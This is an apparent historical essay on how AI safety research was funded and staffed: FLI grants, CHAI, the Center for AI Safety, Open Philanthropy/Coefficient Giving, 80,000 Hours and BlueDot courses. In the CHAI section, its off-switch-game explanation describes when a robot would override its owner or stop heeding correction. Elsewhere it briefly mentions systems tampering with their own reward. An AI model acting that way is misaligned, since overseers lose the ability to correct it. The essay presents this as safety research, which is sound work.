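- Control means that people can still stop and correct the robot after it has started work.

Computer scientists had worked on verification and security for decades, so they could sign the letter and see a place for their research in the agenda without believing that superintelligence was likely. The signatures are therefore good evidence that AI safety had become respectable, but weak evidence that the signatories feared human extinction. The agenda's breadth also made it easy for researchers to describe existing work as safety research, which became a problem once funding was available.

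### Thirty-seven grants

Within two weeks of the conference, Musk promised FLI $10 million for research. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge said that most of the money would go to technical work (CSER, 2015). Musk explained at the time that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed. The letter gave him a public reason for the gift, but he had already praised *Superintelligence* and was advising the Cambridge centre, so he might have funded such research anyway.

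FLI received nearly 300 applications and chose 37. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) describes how the competition worked. Musk contributed about $6 million to this round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000 after deciding that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. FLI announced a total of about $7 million, although its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* now gives the total as $6.5 million.

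The table shows some of the larger and smaller awards. Most figures come from *$11M AI safety research program launched*, by the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Russell's is Open Philanthropy's rounded estimate of his FLI funding, and Grace (2015) reported her own project's award in *New funding for AI Impacts*.

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, Oxford | A centre for AI strategy and policy, shared with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
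| Stuart Russell, Berkeley | Teaching machines what people value | about $340,000 |
| Wendell Wallach, Yale | Workshops on the control of autonomous machines | $180,000 |
| Anna Salamon, Center for Applied Rationality | Rationality training for AI researchers | $111,757 |
| Jacob Steinhardt, Stanford | SPARC, a summer programme in applied rationality | $88,050 |
| Moshe Vardi, Rice | A meeting on AI and the future of work | $69,000 |
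| Katja Grace, AI Impacts | Research on when human-level AI might arrive and what might follow | $49,310 |

Other grants went to established computer scientists. Dietterich proposed methods for a system to notice when it faces a situation its designers never anticipated, and to respond by acting cautiously or asking a person for help. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on AI systems that explain their decisions. Christiano, still a student, planned to study systems that act as their human operator would, without needing approval for every step.

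FLI had to distribute Musk's money for the competition evenly over three years, so funding shorter projects made it difficult to spend the whole budget. Howie Lempel of Open Philanthropy helped applicants spread their budgets over a longer period. FLI also told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and it limited universities to 15% for overheads such as buildings and administration. GiveWell reported that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, and suggested that the small budgets might be part of the reason.

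Those withdrawals may also help explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners. In hindsight this was a serious gap, because deep learning became the basis of the systems alignment researchers now study.

The competition was intended to widen the field, but it depended on people who already knew one another, and some of the money went to insiders. GiveWell disclosed that five applicants had worked for or been associated with the Future of Humanity Institute, where one GiveWell analyst was a research associate. Soares, whose institute submitted two proposals, shared a house with two other GiveWell analysts. GiveWell thought the panel had judged proposals on quality and had favoured neither mainstream academics nor the existing safety community.

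### New research or new labels?

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is the most useful evidence on the grants' effect. FLI reported that after a year and a half the projects had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Those figures show that grantees were active and met people thinking about safety, but they can't show whether grantees would have written much the same papers without the grants.

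Daniel Dewey, who had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, tried to sort the projects by likely effect. He thought four were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and probably would not have happened without the competition. Eight grants went to people or organisations within effective altruism who were fairly likely to have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy also thought that at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy would have gone ahead without the competition.

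Dewey had little confidence in these judgements, because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth. If he was right, though, perhaps a third of the grants paid for promising work that would not otherwise have happened. The less flattering parts of his assessment are more convincing, because he had reason to think well of a competition he had helped to run and FLI's staff reviewed the assessment before publication.

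Open Philanthropy had become more worried about applicants who presented a project as safety research but used the money for work they had already planned. It named no examples, to avoid harming anyone's reputation. The size of the grants makes the worry plausible. Many three-year projects had an average budget of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. A professor with a laboratory to support is unlikely to abandon a research programme for that amount, but might reasonably add a paragraph about safety to a proposal.

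A project's title may not show whether the research is new work on AI safety or existing work relabelled. Stefano Ermon of Stanford, for instance, received a grant for probabilistic reasoning with guarantees against completely unexpected results. Self-driving cars need such guarantees, so a researcher could work on them without thinking about superintelligence, and the work might still help with AI risk. Relabelling wastes a funder's money if the research would have happened anyway, but it may still improve AI safety's reputation and introduce the researcher's students to the field.

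Comparing the winners with applicants who narrowly missed out would help to answer the question. More than 250 teams applied without success, but nobody appears to have checked whether the winners' later papers moved further towards safety than those of the unsuccessful teams.

Open Philanthropy found some effects beyond the grants. An official at the US National Science Foundation, Hector Munoz-Avila, contacted Russell partly because of the open letter, and Russell argued for including language like FLI's in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. This is a small change, but the foundation is a major funder of American computer scientists, including many who would never apply to FLI. Steinhardt also used grant money for a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2016, which Open Philanthropy considered useful for building the field.

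Open Philanthropy thought its contribution had probably added little to these wider effects, because the competition would have gone ahead without it. About eight projects had been below the cut-off before it offered money. After a year, six appeared to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

### From convening to campaigning

FLI later funded people earlier in their careers. In July 2021 it announced a $25 million programme funded by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The programme included fellowships for doctoral students who planned to study how to prevent AI from causing an existential catastrophe. Unlike a small grant to a professor, a fellowship supports a student who has not yet settled on a topic and gives a supervisor a student at little cost. However, fellowships are also likely to attract students who have already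 decided to work on safety, so they may help people stay in the field rather than bring them in.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) continued to hold conferences. Discussions at its 2017 conference in Asilomar, California, led to a set of principles that the deep-learning pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun both signed. Few independent groups could bring together people who disagreed so much. FLI could do so partly because its early requests were modest.

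In March 2023 FLI published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Some researchers in AI ethics objected that it drew attention away from harms already happening. In October 2025 FLI organised a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. Bengio signed both. The letters gave FLI a much larger public audience, but signing the 2025 call would have required a company's research director to oppose their employer's plans, which the 2015 letter had not.

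### A centre inside an AI laboratory

Russell had been supervising related work before he had a centre for it. Nicholas Hay, one of the students at Puerto Rico, was studying how a machine should decide what to think about next, and had long been interested in machines that learn to share human values. By 2016 Russell had several grants, but most of that money was already committed, and he did not plan to announce a new centre without much more.

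Open Philanthropy then granted Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). It hoped the centre would make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and perhaps build a career in it. It also regarded Russell as more focused on the risks than any other mainstream academic of his seniority it knew of. Even so, it saw only a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

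CHAI's founding group included the roboticists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, with others at Cornell and Michigan. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, describes the centre as part of the university's main AI research laboratory. Bostrom's institute in Oxford was positioned differently. CHAI's students published in the same venues as the rest of their department, and colleagues could judge their work by familiar standards.

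Doctoral students at CHAI had ordinary supervisors, wrote papers for machine-learning conferences and defended their theses before other academics. Interns joined for a few months, usually to help a doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher with a project that might become a paper. Both groups could leave with qualifications or publications that employers outside the safety community recognised. MIRI's workshops could not offer a degree or an examiner from outside the network.

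### A machine that does not know what people want

Russell objected to the usual way of designing AI, in which people give a machine a fixed goal and the machine pursues it as well as it can. If the goal is slightly wrong, a more capable machine does more damage. CHAI (2022) describes its aim as redirecting AI research towards "provably beneficial systems" that people can still control as the systems approach or exceed human ability. CHAI's researchers proposed that the machine should try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what those preferences are.

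In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm observes what a person does and infers the goals that would explain it. A person who walks past the tea to make coffee, for example, probably prefers coffee. But as Evans pointed out in his proposal to FLI, these algorithms usually assumed that people plan perfectly, so an algorithm might conclude that a procrastinating student did not want to finish her essay.

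In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a doctoral student, developed a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning with Russell, Abbeel and Dragan. They modelled the person and the machine as partners in a game. Both are scored by the person's preferences, which only the person knows, so the person has a reason to teach and the machine has a reason to ask questions and learn from the answers. If the person wants coffee, the machine learns to make it for them instead of getting coffee for itself.

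The same four researchers used this approach to study whether a machine would let someone switch it off. Suppose a household robot is considering whether to throw out a pile of papers. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its owner wants them gone, which would be worth 10 points to her, and a 40% chance that she wants to keep them, which would cost her 10. The robot has three options:

- If it throws them out, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
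- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the plan and lets her switch it off, she will allow the plan only if she wants it. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does best by leaving the switch under her control. If U is the plan's value to her, acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U over the possibilities the robot considers. Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because she blocks the plan whenever U is negative. This is never lower than E[U] or 0, and it is higher than both whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her. The robot therefore has an incentive to accept correction, because it learns something from her decision that it did not already know.

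The result depends on the robot's uncertainty and the owner's judgement. If the robot is certain of U, waiting gains it nothing. If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, so the robot would do better to act at once if it believed she was wrong more than 40% of the time. The robot also becomes less uncertain as it learns. If its designers left her true preferences out of the possibilities it considers, it could become confident in a wrong answer and stop listening to her. The model therefore still relies on people to get the robot's starting beliefs right.

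Even so, it gave students a precise way to study a worry that had begun with Omohundro's argument about machines protecting themselves. They could change one assumption, work out the consequences and submit a paper. The fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in 2020, also dropped the assumption that an AI system knows the correct objective. Computer science departments around the world already assigned the book, so Russell and Norvig could put the argument into standard course material, which an independent group could not do.

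### Where CHAI's people went

Hadfield-Menell wrote his thesis on the "principal–agent" problem, economists' term for the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you to do what you want. In September 2021 CHAI (2021) reported that he had become an assistant professor at MIT, where he could supervise his own students. Producing new supervisors may be a university centre's most important advantage over a fellowship of a few months, because experienced supervisors are scarce and a doctorate is the usual way to train one.

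The same announcement included four other people. Karthika Mohan, a postdoctoral researcher, became an assistant professor at Oregon State University. Thanard Kurutach finished a thesis on how machines learn and plan, and joined the self-driving car company Cruise as a research engineer. Steven Wang, a research engineer at the centre, began a master's degree at ETH Zurich, and Cody Wild, also a research engineer there, went to Google Research.

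Five people in one announcement are too few to calculate a rate, and it isn't clear from their job titles how much of their later work concerned alignment. Their jobs do show that CHAI's people could get good positions in ordinary universities and companies. This made alignment a less risky subject for a student to choose, though the same qualifications also made it easier to leave.

CHAI had to accept a slower pace in return. A doctorate at an American university commonly takes five years or more, so a student who began in 2016 would have finished when language models were transforming the field. Students also had to choose problems they could publish on with the computers available to them, because university laboratories could not afford to train systems as large as those of the leading companies.

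### Computing, courses and prizes

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit founded in 2022, addressed the shortage of computers. Its *CAIS Field Building* page offers researchers free use of a cluster that can train and run large AI systems. A university researcher could therefore study these systems without taking a job at an AI company or moving to Berkeley.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45*, its review of 2024, reports that the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers since it opened, 77 of them in 2024. Other papers had cited the 109 more than 4,000 times, an average of nearly 40 citations each, though a few papers may account for most of these. The figures suggest that free computing met a demand, but they do not show how many researchers would have found other computers, or chosen another topic, without the cluster.

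The centre also taught newcomers. Its Intro to ML Safety programme added discussion groups and mentors to a course on safety in machine learning. In 2024 it published a textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, and launched an online course with 240 participants. By June 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* advertised a course in partnership with the online education company Coursera. Online courses can reach far more people than a doctoral programme, but enrolment figures do not show who finished or whether anyone went on to do research.

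For people already doing research, the centre organised workshops and social events at AI conferences, where they could meet safety researchers without a separate trip. It also ran SafeBench, a competition for new benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. The competition offered $250,000 in prizes, with five of $20,000 and three of $50,000.

Benchmarks were a good choice for this audience because machine-learning researchers often compete to improve scores on a shared test, so a good safety benchmark could influence people who never entered the competition. But a prize pays for finished work, and a team already building a suitable benchmark could enter it with a new introduction. Researchers could also raise their scores on a poorly designed benchmark without making anything safer, if more capable systems automatically scored higher. The judges therefore had to consider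 what each benchmark measured, as well as whether it was new and well made.

The centre had less influence over each researcher than CHAI had over its students, because a supervisor can spend years discussing why a problem matters, while a cluster user may need only a suitable proposal and an account. The centre could support many more people this way, but it was also easier for researchers to relabel other work as safety research.

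The organisation also took a public position on regulation, which would have been harder for a university centre. It campaigned in 2024 for a California AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed. According to its review, more than 4,000 supporters called the governor's office in September and over 7,000 signed a petition. Researchers who opposed the bill could still use the cluster, but might have been more reluctant to appear in the organisation's annual report.

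## Funding and career advice from effective altruism

Open Philanthropy, which paid to launch Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, grew out of an effort to find charities that save lives cheaply. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. In 2011 Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started the foundation Good Ventures. A joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures became Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025. Effective altruists also built the careers service 80,000 Hours, which has steered many people towards AI safety work.

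### From malaria nets to AI

GiveWell looked for charities whose work was proven, cost-effective and ready to expand. Research on superintelligence could not meet that standard. When Carl Shulman and others introduced Karnofsky to superintelligence and to Nick Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the best way to do good, he found the ideas fun to discuss but did not feel qualified to judge them.

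Karnofsky's change of mind took until early 2015. His longer account of it, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, dates the organisation's first brief investigation to January 2014. The staff then paused to see what would come out of the Puerto Rico conference. Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so experts' silence was poor evidence against the risk. He also resolved to take arguments more seriously when effective altruists he respected thought them important. That policy is sensible when there are no experts to ask, but it makes it easier for members of a movement to persuade one another.

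By then Karnofsky had a different doubt, that AI risk might no longer need a new donor after Elon Musk's gift and the attention to *Superintelligence*. During 2015 Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the Future of Life Institute's grants and hired Daniel Dewey to map the field. That year Karnofsky also came to expect powerful AI sooner than he had. In May 2016 he announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy's senior staff would spend more time on AI that year than on any other cause. His reservations included the danger of an "echo chamber".

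### The argument in numbers

Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance (which other effective altruists call scale), their neglectedness and their tractability. A cause does well if the problem is very large, few people are working on it and extra work would make a difference. In rough terms:

good done per dollar = size of the problem × share of it that extra resources would solve ÷ cost of those resources

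Karnofsky put the chance of "transformative AI" within twenty years at 10% or more. He meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He gave no figure for the chance of catastrophe. If it is 5% given that such AI arrives, and a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 0.10 × 0.05 × 8 billion, or 40 million.

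*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. If another $9 million would remove 1% of the risk from AI, it would save 400,000 lives in expectation, at $22.50 each. If a good malaria charity needs $5,000 to save a life, it could save 1,800 people with the same money, so AI safety work would save more lives if it removed more than 0.0045% of the risk.

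The threshold is so low that many effective altruists found the conclusion hard to reject. But nobody can distinguish a reduction of 0.0045% from no reduction by experiment. Karnofsky had long considered tractability the weakest part of the case, because transformative AI might be more than a century away and work on such a distant technology could easily be futile. He changed his mind partly because researchers had shown him technical problems they could start on, such as stopping a system from tampering with its own reward.

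The work could also do harm. Karnofsky warned that publicity might lead to premature regulation, and that funding research without the support of leading AI researchers might make those researchers take the subject less seriously. Other critics fear that recruiting for AI safety supplies companies with people who make AI more powerful. If so, the large stakes would be an equally strong reason not to do the work.

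A cause becomes less neglected as donors arrive. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a charitable grants platform, lists funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion. Doubling that amount would have to remove about 0.9% of the same risk to match the malaria charity, roughly 200 times the 2017 threshold. The threshold is lower for anyone who now thinks transformative AI is much more likely than Karnofsky did in 2016.

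All of this counts only people alive today. Many effective altruists also count people who could live later, which makes the stakes vastly larger. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that reducing extinction risk this century has astronomical value only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. If humanity faces the same chance of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives is worth v, the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. Removing this century's risk entirely raises that to v/r, a gain of only v, or one century's worth. Some longtermists do expect the risk to fall and stay low, because a well-aligned superintelligence might protect humanity from other threats, but the case for fighting malaria does not depend on that prediction.

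### Paying for newcomers

Open Philanthropy had more money in 2016 than it could readily spend on AI risk, because few organisations were ready to take it. Karnofsky therefore wanted more people, especially those with technical training, to think about the risks. They might be useful later even if the first research projects failed. He called this "pipeline building" and mentioned fellowships as one way to do it.

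He also wanted to know what AI researchers outside his circle thought of the plan. His staff asked for 35 conversations and got 25, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. This was a weak test, because most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question and a few prominent people whom the staff suspected of being sceptical declined to talk.

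Open Philanthropy started a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning in 2018 and later opened broader calls for applications. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), the July edition of Manifund's digest, describes one call that funded graduate school, internships or independent study for people who wanted to work on catastrophic risks. Another funded groups, such as student groups at universities, as well as mentoring, events, shared offices and career advice. A student could therefore join a group, get advice and study for a new career, all with money from the same donor. This helped people who could not otherwise support themselves while they learned. It also meant that one organisation's idea of a promising newcomer could affect a person's career at several points.

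Coefficient Giving's spending on AI has since grown very quickly. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving.

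Coefficient Giving's staff have also sped up their decisions. Dewey once spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research before a grant of $500,000. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after first talking to him. He is setting up an institute to interest leading mathematicians in AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient Giving moves faster because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two years. If it is wrong about the timing, it will have given up some scrutiny for little benefit.

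### 80,000 Hours and the people who name it

80,000 Hours is named after the approximate length of a working life. The organisation publishes articles and a podcast, advises people one to one and runs a job board. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd has written a career guide, and the 2026 edition has a much larger section on AI. Open Philanthropy, the main funder of AI safety jobs, also funds much of the advice to apply for them. One of its grants to 80,000 Hours was for £4,408,000 (about $5.6 million).

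For years the advisers covered many causes, including global poverty, but they have since put AI first. Explaining the change, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off, and that people with different views about how soon powerful AI would arrive might reasonably disagree.

The best evidence of 80,000 Hours' reach comes from surveys of effective altruists. In the *EA Survey 2022*, 13.5% of respondents had first heard of the movement through 80,000 Hours, and 22.6% through personal contact. 58.0% said 80,000 Hours had been important in getting them involved, and 44.0% said the same of personal contact with other members. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that roughly 1,850 people answered the 2024 survey's questions about causes. That year's results also show that just over half of respondents had first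 heard of effective altruism through some form of outreach.

These figures show that 80,000 Hours mattered to many people who stayed in the movement long enough to answer a survey, but they don't measure how many alignment researchers it produced. Someone who credits it may work on animal welfare, and a researcher who read one of its articles but never felt part of effective altruism had little reason to take the survey.

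80,000 Hours' influence may also have been harmful. In a comment on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*, one critic accepted that the organisation had enormous influence but wrote that it had persuaded friends of his to leave very promising careers for AI safety. He also often heard the objection, which he did not claim as his own, that 80,000 Hours was probably more responsible than any other organisation for the effective altruists now making AI more capable. He gave no figures for either claim. Still, his own complaint follows from the organisation's method, because anyone who values AI safety work less than 80,000 Hours does will count some of the career changes it encouraged as losses.

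### The job board

The 80,000 Hours job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, a critic complained that some of these jobs looked like lobbying or engineering support, and that applicants got no warning about the companies' past conduct. 80,000 Hours replied that a job at such a company, even outside safety, could be the best step for some readers. Its general advice, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company* (2024), was "it's complicated", because the answer depended on the company, the work and the person.

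In July 2024, Raemon (2024) asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI jobs altogether, in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*. He wrote that OpenAI had not given a safety team the fifth of its computing power it had promised, and had made departing staff sign agreements not to criticise the company. Two waves of safety researchers had already left. He accepted that a few people might do good there if they had a clear plan and could keep their own judgement, but thought a public job board would mostly send people who didn't meet those conditions.

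Conor Barnes, who ran the board, said that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to preventing catastrophe. But he didn't regard a listing as an endorsement, and he had already limited the OpenAI listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work. He argued that even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world was better off if it succeeded.

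This is a good defence of the security jobs, because it works whether or not OpenAI is trustworthy. The alignment jobs are harder to defend this way. Raemon guessed, with 60% confidence, that one advertised job was mainly about making AI more capable. He asked how Barnes would know if a company had simply labelled such work "alignment". Barnes replied that he did not expect the teams to lie outright when describing themselves. He would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research for about a year, or that changed its stated goal to put less emphasis on safety.

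Barnes's test is useful because outsiders can apply it, but a researcher who took the job could spend most of that year finding out. He also agreed that the note warning applicants about OpenAI was too vague and said he would improve it.

### Jaan Tallinn's fund and the FTX Future Fund

Jaan Tallinn, who began supporting the Singularity Institute in 2010, now gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), founded in 2019. Part-time recommenders assess the applications. In 2025 they recommended about $34 million in grants, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) puts the share for AI at 86%. Applicants who can't wait for a yearly round can ask for a "speculation grant". About 40 people, each with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000, can approve these grants.

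Tallinn's aims, according to Manifund, include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, whereas Karnofsky thought in 2016 that regulating AI at that time would probably be unhelpful. For an organisation campaigning to restrict AI, having a second donor whose views differ from the first's can matter more than how much he can give.

The FTX Future Fund was a third large source of funding for most of 2022. Financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, it opened that February with the goal of giving away at least $100 million within the year. Nick Beckstead ran it. He was a former Open Philanthropy programme officer who had reviewed Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute. The fund made its own grants and gave other people budgets to support projects they liked, so a beginner could sometimes get money by convincing one acquaintance who had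 such a budget. By the middle of the year, the fund had committed about $130 million to AI safety and other causes.

In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their money from FTX, Bankman-Fried's exchange, which could not pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that many grants would probably go unpaid. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

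The collapse hurt people who were waiting for money. It also worried those who had already received it, because creditors' representatives in a bankruptcy may try to recover payments that the company made before it failed. A small organisation might have already spent its grant on salaries and still face a demand to return it.

Other funding also became scarcer at about the same time. Excluding FTX, funding for effective altruism's groups, events, career advice and similar work rose from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022, then fell to $117 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining donor, accounted for most of the rise and fall. Someone who started training for the field when funding was plentiful in 2022 could therefore find a year later that Open Philanthropy had cut back too.

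### New donors, and some familiar ones

Donors expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. The table uses Manifund's figures, many of them estimates.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
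| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Five smaller funders | $17 million | $53 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the philanthropic money in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Its own narrower total of $351 million for 2025 would lower that year's share to 69%. The rows overlap because some funders give to others, and the table excludes safety spending by governments and AI companies.

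The field depends on Moskovitz's money more than Coefficient Giving's shrinking share suggests. He began giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 and is paying $29 million of the $63 million recommended in its main round. He is also helping to pay for Lightcone Commons, a new fund that Oliver Habryka of LessWrong announced in July. But different people choose the grants there, so his money can reach projects that Coefficient Giving's staff would turn down. The evaluators at Lightcone Commons include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose research Open Philanthropy's advisers had mostly found unimpressive.

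The OpenAI Foundation is the largest of the new donors. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Wojciech Zaremba, one of the company's founders, leads the foundation's work on AI risks. In June 2026 the foundation said it was completing more than $130 million in grants for this work. By 1 November it had not published a list of the grants or a way to apply. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away much of their wealth, though the pledges are not legally binding. Such donors could end the field's dependence on Moskovitz, but their grantees might find it awkward to criticise the company whose shares pay for the grants. The Astralis Foundation avoids this problem by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees.

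Coefficient Giving has dealt with a similar conflict. It has begun to invest in companies that work on AI safety and biosecurity. To avoid having a financial interest in the policies it supports, it donates the shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys mosquito nets.

Little of the increase is meant for beginners. The Long-Term Future Fund used to make 100 to 200 grants a year, many of them to individuals. It made only 20 in 2025 and closed in August 2026. A successor has opened but had published no grants by November. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowship while it reconsiders the programme. In September, Coefficient Giving handed over its grants for career changes to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that it also funds.

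### Did one funder shape the research?

Coefficient Giving's staff help create organisations they think should exist, and they encourage grantees to come back with bigger plans. They usually find projects through their own research rather than waiting for applications. When they commit $160 million to one new laboratory, they affect which problems dozens of researchers will work on.

It is harder to show that the field would have studied something else without Open Philanthropy's funding. Alignment research moved from abstract mathematics towards experiments on language models while Open Philanthropy was its main donor, and Open Philanthropy's advisers had favoured that direction. But the models also improved greatly, which gave researchers something to experiment on, and AI companies paid for the same kind of work themselves. MIRI kept to its own agenda despite Open Philanthropy's doubts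 about it, and later received larger grants. A better test would be to follow the projects that Open Philanthropy rejected and see which found money elsewhere.

Karnofsky anticipated part of the problem in 2016. He promised to consult technical experts inside and outside the safety community before making major grants, and to prefer work useful in many possible futures over work that relied on one prediction. His successors have sometimes consulted experts formally. Before one team launched two calls for proposals, it asked 47 senior people working on AI risk whether the funding would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, and only one leaned negative.

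Consultation of this kind can catch a bad idea, but it is less useful for correcting a shared blind spot, since everyone in that survey already worked in the field and some may have hoped for grants themselves. Coefficient Giving has also been looking for other donors to work with. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures that year, across all its causes. The money therefore depends less on one family, but the same staff still advise on where it goes.

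Some organisations have managed to raise money from several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal backers for FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

According to Manifund, 43 of Coefficient Giving's grant staff work on AI-focused teams. If they commit $1 billion in 2026, that is about $23 million each. Coefficient Giving says that staff time limits its work more than money does. A researcher with an unfashionable idea may therefore have trouble getting any of these staff to look at it closely.

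## Introductory courses, camps and bootcamps

BlueDot Impact began as a student discussion group at Cambridge and teaches newcomers through reading and conversation. It has also taken over Coefficient Giving's grants for career changes. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers in small research teams, and bootcamps such as ARENA teach them to build and test AI systems. Some people go through two or three of these programmes, so it is hard to say which one changed their career.

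### From a reading group to BlueDot Impact

In 2020 the only regular AI safety activity in Cambridge was a group that met to discuss papers. Newcomers often couldn't follow the discussion and didn't come back, while experienced members had to keep explaining the same ideas. That November one of the organisers, Dewi Erwan, talked about the problem with Richard Ngo, a doctoral student at the university, who offered to write a syllabus.

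Ngo and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger tried out the first version, called AGI Safety Fundamentals, in early 2021. They taught ten people who ran local AI safety groups, so that those people could teach others. Erwan expected about 50 applications for the second round that summer and received more than 250, perhaps partly because lockdowns kept people at home. He accepted 168 participants and found 28 people to lead their discussions.

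The most widely used introduction to the dangers of advanced AI came from Richard Ngo, who had worked at two of the companies building it. *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022) introduces him as a researcher at OpenAI and former engineer at DeepMind.

Student groups elsewhere could use the syllabus too. The Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) shared it with people running courses, along with a version in which participants did all the reading during a two-hour meeting. Groups no longer needed an expert to choose the readings, but they still needed someone who could answer questions about them.

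The Cambridge team became BlueDot Impact in 2022 and later added courses on AI governance and biosecurity. BlueDot Impact's *About us* reports 400 participants in its first course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. By 2026 the total had passed 10,000. BlueDot had raised $71 million, moved its headquarters to San Francisco and planned to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year.

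### A week of the course

*AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* describes an early version of the course. Participants met in groups of four to six, matched by how much they already knew. Each week they did the readings, then discussed them for an hour and a half with a facilitator, who kept the conversation on topic and helped them form their own opinions. They spent the first half of the course on the arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and the second half on technical proposals for making it safe. After the weekly meetings ended, they had several weeks for a project of their own.

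The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, which another group adapted from the Cambridge syllabus, begins with three required readings on what AI might become and how people might build it. One of them, Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", argues that general methods using more computing power tend to beat methods that rely on human expertise. Eric Drexler's argument that companies could develop many limited AI services instead of a single agent appears only as an optional summary. A participant who did only the required reading that week could miss one of the best-developed alternatives to the usual picture of superintelligence.

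The technical course included little practical work and covered little governance, which had its own readings and later its own course. In 2021 some participants found the readings too abstract and wanted more about current AI systems. One came away thinking the AI safety community was too insular, and another came to value research like OpenAI's more than research like MIRI's. These are individual reactions, but they matter more now that thousands of people have started from versions of the same reading list.

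Half of the 2021 participants filled in a form at the end. Of these, 42% had become more worried about AI and 5% less worried. One person, who had considered working on AI safety for five years, decided against it. That was a useful result for them, though BlueDot would not count it as a career change.

*AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67% of that round's participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project. BlueDot's total of 10,000 people therefore probably includes many who stopped early.

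### What happened to the 2022 participants

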